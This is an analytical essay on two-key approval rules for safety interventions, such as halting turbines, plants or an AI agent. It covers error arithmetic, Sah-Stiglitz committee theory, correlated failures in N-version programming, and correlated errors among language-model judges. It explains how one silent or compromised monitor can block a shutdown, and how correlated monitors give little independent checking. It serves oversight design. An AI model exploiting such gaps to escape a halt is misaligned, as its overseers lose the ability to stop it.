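# Two-key oversight: when independent monitors must jointly approve a safety intervention

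## What a two-key rule is, and which act it holds back

A two-key rule allows an action only if two parties agree to it. It is best known from nuclear missiles and bank vaults, where it keeps one person from launching an attack or stealing alone. The same rule can also apply to an action meant to prevent harm, such as halting a machine or shutting down an AI agent. Two parties then watch for danger, and the halt happens only if both approve it.

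Large steam turbines are an industrial example. Steam pushes a turbine's rotor along its axis, and a thrust bearing holds the rotor in place with a wedge of oil. If the bearing fails, the rotor shifts and its spinning parts can rub against the fixed ones. EPRI, the research institute of the American electricity industry, advises operators in a 2020 technical brief to shut the unit down when this happens. Operators detect the shift with probes that measure the rotor's position. Bently Nevada, which makes such equipment, built an instrument that reads two probes aimed at the same collar on the shaft, each with its own alarm threshold. In the setting the company strongly recommends, the danger relay acts only when both readings are past their thresholds at the same time.

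Bently Nevada's *3300/20 Dual Thrust Position Monitor* (2007) explains that two probes must agree because a broken probe can produce the same signal as a rotor that has moved. A fault in a single probe could therefore stop a healthy turbine, but when two must agree, a fault in one doesn't stop it as long as the other still reads normal. A plug-in jumper switches the instrument to a different rule, under which either probe can set off the danger relay alone. The operating manual, *Dual Thrust Monitor Operation*, gives this more sensitive setting for less critical applications.

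### The approval rules and the default

Here, a *monitor* is a person, institution or program that judges whether a situation is dangerous and holds one key. In the turbine, each probe with its threshold is a monitor. The *intervention* is the protective act the monitors are deciding on, such as a pause, shutdown, rollback or rescue. A human monitor approves it by saying so or signing, while a probe's reading counts as approval when it passes the threshold. The *default* is whatever happens while nobody has made a valid decision, which for a turbine means that it keeps turning.

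Under a *joint-approval rule*, or two-key rule, the intervention happens only if both monitors approve it. Under a *single-approval rule*, it happens if either monitor approves it. Engineers call these AND voting and OR voting. Both are cases of a *k-of-n rule*, where the intervention happens if at least k of n monitors approve it. Joint approval is 2-of-2 and single approval is 1-of-2. Systems that protect turbines from spinning too fast commonly use 2-of-3. According to Istec's *What does the API Standard 670 state about overspeed detection systems?*, the American Petroleum Institute's standard for such equipment requires three independent measuring circuits, any two of which can shut the machine down.

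| Monitor A | Monitor B | Joint approval | Single approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| approves | approves | intervention | intervention |
| approves | does not approve | default | intervention |
| does not approve | approves | default | intervention |
| does not approve | does not approve | default | default |

The two rules differ only in the middle rows, where one monitor approves and the other does not. The other monitor may have found nothing wrong, or it may still be looking, be asleep or have lost power. Under joint approval, the default stays in place in all of these cases.

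That makes the default as important as the number of keys. Suppose a plant's licence let the turbine run only while both monitors kept certifying that it was safe. The operator would still need two approvals from the same two monitors, but now the turbine would stop if either one failed to certify. Saying that an operation "requires two approvals" is therefore incomplete without saying what happens when one is missing.

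### Keys on the danger and keys on the protection

The crews of the Minuteman, the American land-based nuclear missile, work under the most famous two-person rule. The National Park Service's *Missileers* describes the Cold War routine, in which two officers went on duty together in an underground capsule that nobody could enter alone. At the start of the shift, each put a personal padlock on the metal box that held the launch keys. If a launch order came, the officers compared its code with the authentication codes they held, and both had to agree the order was genuine. Each then put a key into a separate console, and they turned the keys together. The switches were 12 feet apart, according to the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*, so one person could not turn both at once.

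Even then, the missiles would not launch until another control centre or an airborne command post sent a second launch vote. Wiese describes much the same arrangement in *The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force account of the present Minuteman III. Each crew turns one key and three other switches at the same time, and a launch requires votes from two crews.

Here the dangerous act requires both keys. The missile stays in its silo by default, and it remains there if one officer refuses, doubts the code or has collapsed, unless enough other crews vote to launch. Computer security borrowed the idea under the name "separation of privilege". In *Star Wars and Separation of Privilege*, Shostack quotes the classic statement by Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), who give bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons as examples. They write that once two separate people or programs hold the keys, "no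 single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to compromise what the lock protects.

A two-key rule has the opposite effect when it governs a protective act, such as stopping a turbine. Either officer can prevent a dangerous launch by refusing to turn a key, but a monitor who refuses to approve a shutdown can keep a failing bearing in service. Because either monitor can block the shutdown, one accident, deception or breach of trust is again enough to defeat the protection.

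The point is one of logic. "Stop only if both approve stopping" is the same rule as "continue if either wants to continue", provided that silence counts as wanting to continue. The machine runs on whenever it is false that A and B both approve, and that is false exactly when at least one of them does not:

not (A and B) = (not A) or (not B)

By the same reasoning, under any k-of-n rule it takes n − k + 1 monitors withholding approval to keep the machine running. Under joint approval, one monitor is enough. Under single approval, both must withhold approval for a danger to go unstopped. Under 2-of-3, a trip needs two approvals and blocking it takes two refusals, so no single sensor can force or block an overspeed trip.

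"Both inspectors must approve a shutdown" and "the plant keeps running as long as one inspector is content" describe the same rule. A safety committee might readily accept the first wording, since a second signature sounds like an extra precaution, but it would probably balk at the second.

### Why anyone wants a second key on a halt

False alarms cost money. Meggitt, another maker of monitoring equipment, points out that tripping one machine often stops a whole process, which can take many hours to restart, sometimes more than a day. The company treats this as an economic problem and rarely a safety problem, because a stopped machine is conventionally considered safe.

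That convention does not transfer well to aircraft. An aircraft in flight has no stopped state to fall back on, and a protective act at the wrong moment can itself be dangerous. The Boeing 737 MAX had a software function called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down. Boeing says it was meant to act in manual flight, with the flaps up, when the wing met the air at a steep angle. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months. According to the US aviation regulator's review of what went wrong, quoted by the Senate Commerce Committee, erroneous data from a single angle sensor activated MCAS in the original design and could do so repeatedly.

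The redesigned software compares readings from both sensors. If they disagree by 5.5 degrees or more with the flaps retracted, MCAS does not activate and an indicator alerts the pilots, according to AIN's *Boeing Details 737 Max Updates* (2019). The software compares two readings rather than counting two alarms, but this works like a second key because one faulty sensor can no longer make MCAS move the aircraft's nose.

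The other reason for a second key is abuse. Someone who can halt a plant alone could use that power to extort money, help a competitor or win an internal quarrel. Military planners worry about such abuse even where stopping would seem harmless. The missile force has two aims, officers explain to Wiese: to prevent any launch without the President's order, and to ensure a launch when he gives one. A crew that tried to inhibit an authorised launch would defeat the second aim, so several other crews can override it. Most people would want such a crew to succeed, but the Air Force would see a single party abusing a power to stop.

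Requiring a second key to halt the plant takes away the leverage each monitor had from being able to stop it alone, but it lets either monitor keep the plant running by refusing to approve a halt. An owner with something to hide now has to win over only one of the two.

### What the second key costs

The pair misses every danger that either monitor misses, so joint approval can never catch more dangers than the weaker monitor would catch alone. Not all equipment makers present it this way. Bently Nevada claims that its two-out-of-two setting gives "optimum protection against both false trips and missed trips". Meggitt says that with the same kind of voting, the system will miss a trip if even one channel malfunctions. An article in the refining trade magazine PTQ (*Q2 2024 Issue*, 2024) takes a middle position: false trips fall significantly, but the chance that the system fails when needed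 "does not improve much".

Logic supports Meggitt on missed trips, although it matters how a probe fails. If a broken probe reads as a permanent alarm, the fault Bently Nevada describes, the healthy probe alone determines whether the turbine trips. The turbine is then about as well protected as it would be by one good probe. If the broken probe reads normal, the turbine won't trip even when the other probe signals an alarm. In both cases, the second probe adds nothing to the detection of real danger. It does reduce false alarms, which may well be worthwhile.

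MCAS has the same drawback. Good Morning America's *Boeing reveals proposed updates to 737 MAX* reports that, under the update Boeing first proposed, a large disagreement between the sensors disables MCAS for the rest of the flight. If the wing later does meet the air at a steep angle, the pilots have to deal with it without MCAS. Boeing evidently preferred that risk after two crashes.

Joint approval can also delay an intervention, because it takes effect only when the slower monitor approves, while single approval takes effect when the faster one does. If one monitor needs two minutes to reach a judgement and the other needs ten, the stop comes after two minutes under single approval and after ten under joint approval. The turbine instrument also requires both readings to be past their thresholds at the same time, so an alarm that clears before the other begins has no effect. When the two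 monitors are separate institutions, the wait can be much longer and the reasons for it political. In Bosnia from 1993 to 1995, for example, NATO could not bomb until the United Nations also approved.

### Arrangements that only look like joint approval

If a chemical plant requires both the shift supervisor and the safety engineer to approve an emergency shutdown, it is using joint approval, because both answer the same question, whether the situation is dangerous enough to stop the plant, and either can prevent the shutdown by withholding approval.

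Many plants involve more than one person in a shutdown without giving each of them a key. The supervisor might order the shutdown, a technician close the valves and an auditor check the log the next morning. This arrangement, called separation of duties, makes fraud and concealment harder because no one person handles the whole process, but only the supervisor decides whether to shut down. Or the supervisor might have to consult the engineer but remain free to shut down over her objection. The engineer may then have considerable influence, but she cannot block the shutdown.

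Two people may also carry out one person's decision, and the missile crew, though a famous example of two-key control, is close to this. The National Park Service stresses that only the President could authorise a launch. The officers judged together whether the order was authentic, and each held a key on that question, but nobody asked them whether the launch was a good idea. The second person holds a key to the decision itself if the rules let her refuse because she thinks the act is a mistake, even when everything she checked is in order, and her refusal prevents the act.

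### Three ways to stall

At the plant, the pressure is rising and no shutdown has come. We call any failure to decide in time a *stall*. The owner cannot tell what caused the stall just from seeing that the plant is still running.

The supervisor may think there is a leak while the engineer thinks the gauge is broken. More evidence, such as a reading from another gauge, could settle the disagreement. At the time, the disagreement is not obviously a failure, because the plant has a second key so that either of them can block a shutdown the other wrongly wants. If the gauge is broken, the engineer has saved the plant from an expensive false alarm.

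In *mutual waiting*, both people suspect a leak, and each would approve the shutdown if they expected the other to, but neither moves first. In game theory, a Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each party, in which nobody could do better by changing only their own choice. Both approving can be a Nash equilibrium, and so can both waiting, because a lone approval does not trigger the shutdown and may leave the person who gave it to explain why only they panicked.

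*Deadlock* is a state in which each party waits for something that only another waiting party can supply, so none can proceed. Suppose that, under their manuals, the supervisor may not sign a shutdown order without the engineer's written hazard assessment, and she may not write one until he has signed an order. Even if both are certain that there is a leak, and each is certain that the other agrees, the plant keeps running until somebody breaks a procedure or a third person with the authority to waive one steps in. In mutual waiting, by contrast, either could sign at any moment and would sign given a good reason to expect the other's signature.

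## False alarms and missed dangers under each rule

This analysis sets stalls aside for now and assumes that both monitors examine every case, reach a judgement in time and report it honestly. They will still make mistakes, and the approval rule determines how each monitor's mistakes turn into mistakes by the pair.

In the running example, 1% of cases are dangerous. Each monitor misses 10% of the dangerous cases and raises a false alarm in 5% of the safe ones. Within each group of cases, the monitors err independently of one another. If they tended to make the same errors, every figure below for two or three monitors would change.

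### How the errors combine

Write m for one monitor's miss rate and f for its false-alarm rate. Under joint approval, the pair catches a danger only if both monitors catch it, which has probability (1 − m)². The pair's miss rate is therefore

1 − (1 − m)² = 1 − 0.9² = 0.19

A safe activity stops only if both monitors raise a false alarm in the same case:

f² = 0.05² = 0.0025

Under single approval the two formulas change places. A danger gets through only if both monitors miss it, and one false alarm from either is enough to stop a safe activity:

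misses: m² = 0.1² = 0.01
false alarms: 1 − (1 − f)² = 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975

For 2-of-3, add a third monitor with the same error rates. The trio misses a danger if exactly two of them miss it, which can happen in three ways, or if all three do:

misses: 3m²(1 − m) + m³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028
false alarms: 3f²(1 − f) + f³ = 0.007125 + 0.000125 = 0.00725

Out of 10,000 cases, 100 are dangerous and 9,900 are safe, which gives the counts in the last two columns.

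| Rule | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Dangers missed | Needless stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor alone | 10% | 5% | 10 | 495 |
| Joint approval | 19% | 0.25% | 19 | about 25 |
| Single approval | 1% | 9.75% | 1 | about 965 |
| 2-of-3 | 2.8% | 0.725% | about 3 | about 72 |

Requiring a second monitor's approval cuts needless stops by a factor of 20 but nearly doubles missed dangers. If all n monitors must approve, the miss rate is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which rises to 27% with three monitors and 41% with five. The 2-of-3 rule produces fewer needless stops and fewer missed dangers than a single monitor, because two monitors can outvote a third that raises a false alarm or misses a danger.

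### What the errors cost

Let L be the loss from leaving a danger unstopped and C the cost of stopping a safe activity. A correct stop counts as free here (if it also costs something, read L as the loss over and above that cost). The expected loss per case is then

0.01 × miss rate × L + 0.99 × false-alarm rate × C

The table gives it in units of C for two levels of danger.

| Rule | L = 100C | L = 10C |
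|---|---|---|
| One monitor alone | 0.100 + 0.050 = 0.150 | 0.010 + 0.050 = 0.060 |
| Joint approval | 0.190 + 0.002 = 0.192 | 0.019 + 0.002 = 0.021 |
| Single approval | 0.010 + 0.097 = 0.107 | 0.001 + 0.097 = 0.098 |
| 2-of-3 | 0.028 + 0.007 = 0.035 | 0.003 + 0.007 = 0.010 |

(The unrounded figure for joint approval at L = 100C is 0.1925.) At L = 100C, a plant with one monitor would do better to rely on that monitor alone than to add a second key, because the extra misses cause much more loss than the avoided false alarms would have. At L = 10C, the loss under joint approval is less than a quarter of the loss under single approval. Single approval is then barely better than never stopping the plant, with a loss of 0.098 per case against 0.100.

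The two rules break even where the extra misses under joint approval cost as much as the extra false alarms under single approval:

0.01 × (0.19 − 0.01) × L = 0.99 × (0.0975 − 0.0025) × C
0.0018 L = 0.09405 C
L/C = 52.25

So single approval is better if an unstopped danger costs more than about 52 needless stops, and joint approval is better if it costs less. With p for the share of dangerous cases, the general formula is

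L/C = [(1 − p)/p] × [f(1 − f)] / [m(1 − m)]

The break-even depends heavily on how rare danger is. If only one case in a thousand were dangerous, joint approval would remain the better rule until L reached about 527C. Choosing between the rules therefore requires knowing how often cases are dangerous, as well as how bad a disaster would be.

A lone monitor's error rates and expected loss lie halfway between those of the two rules, so it is never the best or worst of the three arrangements, except at the break-even point, where all three tie. The 2-of-3 rule beats joint approval once L/C exceeds about 2.9 and beats single approval until L/C reaches about 496. These comparisons leave out the cost of the third monitor. At L = 100C, the 2-of-3 rule reduces expected loss by about 0.07C per case compared with single approval, so the third monitor is worth adding if it costs less than that per case.

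### Hierarchies and polyarchies

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz 1985, published in the *American Economic Review* in 1986) analyses this trade-off in how organisations choose projects. It compares two arrangements. In a *hierarchy*, a lower bureau screens every project and forwards the ones it accepts to a higher bureau, so a project goes ahead only if both accept it. In a *polyarchy*, two firms screen projects separately, and either can accept a project that the other has rejected.

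If the projects are safety interventions, a hierarchy corresponds to joint approval and a polyarchy to single approval. A good project is a halt when there is real danger, which saves L, and a bad project is a halt of something safe, which costs C. Sah and Stiglitz prove that a polyarchy accepts more of the good projects and more of the bad ones than a hierarchy does, however one defines good and bad, as long as the screening standard is the same in both.

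They also derive the break-even with an intuitive argument. Both systems accept a project when both screens accept it and reject it when both screens reject it. The systems differ only on projects with mixed reviews, where one screen accepts and the other rejects. A polyarchy is better if these projects are worth accepting on average; otherwise, a hierarchy is better.

In the running example, the monitors disagree on 18% of the dangerous cases and 9.5% of the safe ones. In 10,000 cases, they disagree on 18 dangerous cases and about 940 safe ones, or roughly 52 safe cases for every dangerous one. Stopping when they disagree is therefore worthwhile only if L is more than 52 times C.

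A hierarchy has one advantage that these error rates don't measure. Sah and Stiglitz (1988) point out in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* that reviewing in sequence can take much less evaluation than a committee in which everyone reviews everything. Under joint approval, the second monitor needs to review only the 585 of 10,000 cases that the first has approved for a halt. Under single approval, it must review the other 9,415. If the second monitor is an expensive expert, this difference could matter more than the harm from needless stops. But a polyarchy needs less coordination, since either firm can act without telling the other what it has decided.

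### Lowering both thresholds

All these figures hold each monitor's alarm threshold fixed, but a sensible designer would adjust it to suit the approval rule. A monitor should require stronger evidence to approve a halt when its approval alone stops the plant than when a second monitor must also approve.

Sah and Stiglitz prove a version of this. In their model, each screen sees a project's value with some random error and accepts the project if the observed value is above a cut-off. The profit-maximising cut-offs are stricter in a polyarchy than in a hierarchy. This is because nobody rechecks what a firm in a polyarchy accepts, and some of the projects it sees are the other firm's rejects, whereas both bureaus in a hierarchy check every project that goes ahead.

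For the running example, the size of the effect depends on how many extra false alarms a monitor must accept to miss fewer dangers. Suppose each monitor reduces its evidence to a score and approves a halt when the score is high enough. Suppose also that scores for safe cases follow a normal distribution, and scores for dangerous cases follow the same distribution shifted upwards. A false-alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 10% then imply that the distributions are 2.93 standard deviations apart, with the threshold 1.64 standard deviations above the average safe score.

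With two keys and L = 100C, the threshold that minimises the expected loss is much lower, at 0.89. Each monitor misses only 2.1% of dangers but raises a false alarm in 18.6% of safe cases. The requirement for a second key blocks most of those false alarms. The next table compares the rules, each at its best common threshold.

| Rule, at L = 100C | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Expected loss | Loss at the old threshold |
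|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor alone | 7.1% | 7.2% | 0.143 | 0.150 |
| Joint approval | 4.2% | 3.5% | 0.076 | 0.192 |
| Single approval | 3.4% | 4.2% | 0.076 | 0.107 |
| 2-of-3 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 0.029 | 0.035 |

Joint approval improves the most, with its loss falling by about 60%. Its loss now equals that of single approval, whose monitors need a higher threshold than before, and is little more than half that of a lone monitor. With well-chosen thresholds, adding a second key can never do worse than using one monitor alone, because the designer could always set the second monitor to approve everything. The second key increased the loss at the old threshold only because nobody had adjusted the monitors for it.

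The two rules tie only when L = 100C. Because one case in a hundred is dangerous, misses and false alarms matter almost equally overall at that ratio. At L = 1,000C and the old threshold, the expected loss is 1.90 under joint approval and 0.20 under single approval. With the best thresholds, these losses fall to 0.23 and 0.19. This removes most of the extra loss from requiring a second key, but single approval still has the lower loss when the stakes are high.

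Adjusting the cut-offs can reverse the effect of rarity. With fixed cut-offs, Sah and Stiglitz find that the hierarchy does better relative to the polyarchy as good projects become scarcer. But in their example with equal gains and losses, where each system sets its own cut-offs, the polyarchy earns more whenever good projects are in the minority. Both systems become stricter when most projects are bad, and the polyarchy's second screen can then accept good projects that the first rejected.

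How much of this a designer can recover depends on the monitor. An engineer can lower the trip settings on two turbine probes in an afternoon. It is harder to tell two safety officers to sign shutdown orders in nearly one in five safe cases and trust each other to catch most of the mistakes. Officers who worry about their reputations may not follow that instruction. A company that only adds a second signature to an existing shutdown procedure should expect the losses in the last column.

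### The best rule for any panel

Each monitor's vote is evidence about danger. Before anyone votes, the odds of danger are 1 to 99. An approval is 18 times as likely in a dangerous case as in a safe one (0.90/0.05), so it multiplies the odds by 18. A refusal is 9.5 times as likely in a safe case (0.95/0.10), so it divides them by 9.5. Stopping is worthwhile when the odds of danger are higher than C to L, which is 1 to 100 when L = 100C.

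| Votes | Odds of danger |
|---|---|
| 2 approvals out of 2 | 3.3 to 1 |
| 1 approval out of 2 | 1 to 52 |
| 2 approvals out of 3 | 1 to 2.9 |
| 1 approval out of 3 | 1 to 496 |

This table includes every break-even ratio given earlier for the fixed thresholds. At L = 100C, one approval out of two justifies a stop, but one out of three does not.

Sah and Stiglitz use the same reasoning to find the best k for a committee of any size. The best k rises as the committee grows, but more slowly than the committee does. In the running example at L = 100C, the best rules are 1-of-2, 2-of-3, 2-of-4 and 3-of-5. Unanimity is best only if one refusal should be enough to prevent the halt when every other monitor approves. The larger the committee, the less harmful or the rarer the danger must be for that to hold.

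Monitors may differ in accuracy. In *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, Nitzan and Paroush (1982) consider people who share a goal but differ in their ability to identify the right action. Suppose monitor A misses only 2% of dangers and raises a false alarm in 1% of safe cases, while B has the same error rates as before. The odds of danger are about 1 to 10 if A approves and B refuses, and about 1 to 272 if B approves and A refuses. With L = 100C, the best rule is to follow A's decision and ignore B's.

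That is an extreme case of a general method. Each vote multiplies the odds of danger by some factor, and the logarithm of that factor can serve as the vote's weight, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition. The plant should stop when the total exceeds a threshold set by L, C and the rarity of danger. Nitzan and Paroush show in *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision* that simple majority, weighted majority, biased majorities and obedience to a single expert can each be the best rule, depending on the circumstances. In *Are qualified majority rules special?*, Nitzan and Paroush (1984) work out how large a majority a group should require, given its size, its members' ability and its initial bias towards the status quo.

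The running example also needs monitors whose error rates differ between dangerous and safe situations. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan (2016), in *Is Diversity in Capabilities Desirable When Adding Decision Makers?*, credit the 1988 paper by Sah and Stiglitz with allowing for this, and mention medical tests that are more reliable for sick patients than for healthy ones. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan (1997) give the best rule for that setting in *The Optimal Decision Rule for Fixed-Size Committees in Dichotomous Choice Situations*.

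From this point of view, requiring approval from two equally weighted monitors is a special case, and there is little reason to expect it to be the best one. The argument assumes, however, that monitors can only vote yes or no. Sah and Stiglitz justify this on the grounds that sharing and processing everything each member knows takes effort. If two monitors can easily compare their readings, they should do that before anyone counts votes, because a split between a confident monitor and a doubtful one should count differently from a split between two doubtful ones.

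### Shutdown logic in process plants

Chemical plants and refineries choose between these rules when they install an automatic shutdown. A *safety instrumented function* consists of sensors that detect a danger such as excessive pressure, a logic unit that triggers a shutdown, and valves that close. Engineers write its voting rules as 1oo2 (single approval), 2oo2 (joint approval) and 2oo3 (approval by two of three).

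Safety engineers describe a safety function's errors with two numbers. The *probability of failure on demand* is the chance that the function fails to act when there is a real danger, which corresponds to the miss rate. The *spurious trip rate* is the number of shutdowns per hour that occur without any danger. In these systems, both kinds of error come mainly from faulty equipment, such as a valve that jams open or a wire that breaks.

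Kenexis' *Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS* (2018) explains the wiring. The plant runs only while current flows through the sensors' switches. In a 1oo2 system the switches are in series, so opening either one cuts the current. In a 2oo2 system they are in parallel, so both must open. A broken wire or a loss of power therefore counts as a vote to stop, and a monitor silenced by either fault cannot block a 2oo2 shutdown. A switch whose contacts have welded shut still can, because it never votes to stop, and nobody discovers the fault until the next test or emergency.

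Kenexis gives these figures for identical devices, with the spurious trip rates converted here into average intervals.

| Voting | Probability of failure on demand | Average time between spurious trips |
|---|---|---|
| One device (1oo1) | 3.3% | 25 years |
| 1oo2 | 0.14% | 13 years |
| 2oo2 | 6.6% | 39,000 years |
| 2oo3 | 0.43% | 13,000 years |

The results for failure on demand closely match the running example. Requiring two votes doubles the probability of failure, and accepting either vote (1oo2) makes it tiny. The 1oo2 figure is about a third higher than the square of 3.3% because both devices go untested for the same stretch of time. Each is most likely to have failed unnoticed just before a test, so the chance that both have failed is concentrated in that period.

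The 39,000-year figure is doubtful because it appears to assume that the two devices fail independently. *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) shows that a 2oo2 system with independent faults trips spuriously only if the second device fails while the first is still out of order. The rate is twice the square of one device's rate, multiplied by the repair time, and a repair time of 72 hours reproduces the figure from Kenexis. Ye's full formula also includes faults that hit both devices at once. If one fault in twenty were of that kind, the interval would fall to about 500 years.

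Suppose such a plant faces a real emergency once every ten years. On the published figures, and counting only these two kinds of error, 2oo2 has a lower expected loss than 1oo2 only if a missed emergency is less than about 12 times as harmful as a spurious trip. If it is 100 times as harmful (L = 100C), the expected yearly loss is about 0.04C for 2oo3, 0.09C for 1oo2, 0.37C for one device and 0.66C for 2oo2. The four rules rank in the same order in the running example.

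Engineers usually set a target for failure on demand, called a safety integrity level (SIL), then look for an arrangement that meets it without too many spurious trips, rather than minimising a single sum like this. SIL 1 requires a probability of failure on demand below 10%, SIL 2 below 1% and SIL 3 below 0.1%. Kenexis recommends a single device if it can meet both goals, since it is the cheapest and easiest to maintain. If a single device isn't safe enough and the plant can tolerate more spurious trips, 1oo2 is the choice. Joint approval is suitable only for undemanding targets such as SIL 1. The more expensive 2oo3 is popular for SIL 2 and SIL 3 where the spurious trips of 1oo2 would be intolerable, although PTQ notes that it does no better than 1oo2 on missed dangers or 2oo2 on spurious trips.

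The governing standard is IEC 61511, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. Its first part, IEC (2016), covers these systems from specification and design to operation and maintenance. The set that IEC (2026) put on sale in February still contains that edition, with a 2017 amendment. According to PTQ, IEC 61511 and its parent standard, IEC 61508, both require a minimum *hardware fault tolerance* for a given SIL, meaning the number of dangerous faults a system can tolerate. A k-of-n system can tolerate n − k of them, which is one for both 1oo2 and 2oo3 and zero for 2oo2, so adding a second device under joint approval does not increase hardware fault tolerance.

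According to Ye, clause 10.3.2 of the standard also limits false alarms by requiring the plant to specify a maximum spurious trip rate for every safety function. Ye reports that safety engineers often ignore this requirement because they concentrate on failure on demand. Lundteigen and Rausand observe in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips* that the standard requires designers to consider spurious trips but does not say how.

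They also argue that C should include more than lost production, because a needless shutdown stresses equipment and the restart brings its own hazards. Ye adds that operators who no longer trust a shutdown function may bypass it, sometimes permanently, and a bypassed function misses every danger.

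## When the monitors share errors, or one is compromised

The figures so far apply to monitors that err independently, so when one raises a false alarm, the other still has only a 5% chance of doing the same. Real monitors' errors are often not independent. Two turbine probes aimed at the same collar will both give wrong readings if the collar comes loose, and two engineers who learned from the same manual may misjudge the same leak.

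### How correlation changes the error rates

The *error correlation*, r, measures how far two monitors' mistakes coincide. For every safe case, write 1 if a monitor raises a false alarm and 0 if it does not. The statistical correlation between the two monitors' columns of numbers is r. It is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they err in exactly the same cases. If both have false-alarm rate f, the probability that both raise a false alarm in the same safe case is

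f² + r f(1 − f)

Here f² is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and r f(1 − f) is the excess. In the running example with r = 0.4, this gives

0.0025 + 0.4 × 0.0475 = 0.0215

Joint false alarms therefore rise from 0.25% of safe cases to 2.15%. In 10,000 cases, the plant stops needlessly about 213 times instead of 25.

Missed dangers move the other way. The same formula, with the miss rate m in place of f, gives a probability of 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.046 that both monitors miss the same danger. Under joint approval the pair misses a danger if at least one monitor does:

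0.1 + 0.1 − 0.046 = 0.154

The miss rate falls from 19% to 15.4% because more of the two monitors' misses now land on the same dangers.

| Rule | Misses, r = 0 | Misses, r = 0.4 | False alarms, r = 0 | False alarms, r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor alone | 10% | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Joint approval | 19% | 15.4% | 0.25% | 2.15% |
| Single approval | 1% | 4.6% | 9.75% | 7.85% |

Every figure for r = 0.4 lies 40% of the way from the figure for independent monitors to the figure for a single monitor. The pair errs as often as it would if the second monitor copied the first in 40% of cases and judged independently in the rest. As r approaches 1, the pair's error rates approach those of a single monitor, but the plant still has to wait for both approvals.

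Correlated errors make the second key less effective, which raises the expected loss only if the second key was worth having. At L = 10C it was worth having, and correlation raises the expected loss under joint approval from about 0.021C to 0.037C per case. At L = 100C, with the original thresholds, the second key did more harm than good, so correlation lowers the loss from 0.192C to 0.175C. The break-even point between joint and single approval stays at about L = 52C, as long as r is the same in safe and dangerous cases.

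Correlation also makes two approvals weaker evidence of danger. If the monitors are independent, the odds of danger after both approve are 3.3 to 1. If r = 0.4, the odds are only 1 to 2.5, not much better than the 1 to 5.5 after one monitor's approval.

Lowering both thresholds also works less well when the monitors share errors, because it relies on each monitor to catch the other's false alarms. At L = 100C, the best thresholds for independent monitors reduced the loss under joint approval to 0.076C. If r were 0.4 at those thresholds, the loss would be about 0.13C.

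In practice, r may differ between safe and dangerous cases. A two-key rule works best when the monitors raise false alarms for unrelated reasons but miss the same dangers. With r = 0 in safe cases and r = 1 in dangerous ones, joint approval would miss 10% of dangers, the same as a lone monitor, and raise false alarms in only 0.25% of safe cases.

### Programs that fail together

The best-known test of independence comes from software. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, and a vote among the results is supposed to correct any one team's mistakes. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students agreed not to discuss the work,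 and each program had to pass 200 test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared their output with a thoroughly tested reference program's.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 gave the right answer more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, when about 127 would be expected if the programs failed independently, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two of those cases, eight programs failed.

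About half of the faults turned up in more than one program. For example, several students had to check whether three points lay on a straight line. The angle between them is then either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of these cases. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Using students from two universities did not help, since every shared fault Knight and Leveson examined involved programs from both.

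Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working independently make mistakes in the same places. They caution that they tested only one small application and that their result doesn't show that N-version programming is useless. Supporters of the method still attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of these critics had misdescribed it.

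*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. The agents wrote 48 acceptable programs in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, while about 115 would be expected if their failures were independent. Many programs made the same geometrical mistake, testing the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

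Taking a majority vote among three programs still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst trio failed 419 times. At the 95th percentile, though, failures fell only from 429 to 419. Voting can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share.

These experiments could detect shared failures because hundreds of such failures occurred. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that for software that must almost never fail, no experiment can justify assuming independence. A plant owner with two very good monitors has much the same problem, since joint failures may be too rare to measure their rate before one causes harm.

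### Nine judges and about two votes

Developers increasingly use language models to judge other models' work, and often poll several in the hope that one will catch what another misses. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer.

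Individual judges were wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs, and the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. To express this as a number of *effective votes*, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics. For k judges with average error correlation r̄, it is

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) r̄)

The formula comes from asking how much the share of judges in error varies from one item to the next. With independent judges, individual mistakes tend to average out, and the variance of that share is one judge's variance divided by k. Correlation multiplies the variance by 1 + (k − 1) r̄. The effective number is the size of an independent panel with the same variance. For Kohli's panel it is

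9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

When judges' errors have a correlation of 0.391, adding more judges hardly helps, because together they can never amount to more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent votes. Two monitors whose errors have a correlation of 0.4 amount to 1.43 independent votes.

All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs, and they were wrong on 9.1% of them. Kohli calculates that if the judges' errors had been independent, unanimous verdicts would have been wrong only about 0.02% of the time. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of pairs, practically the same as the best single judge at 71.8%.

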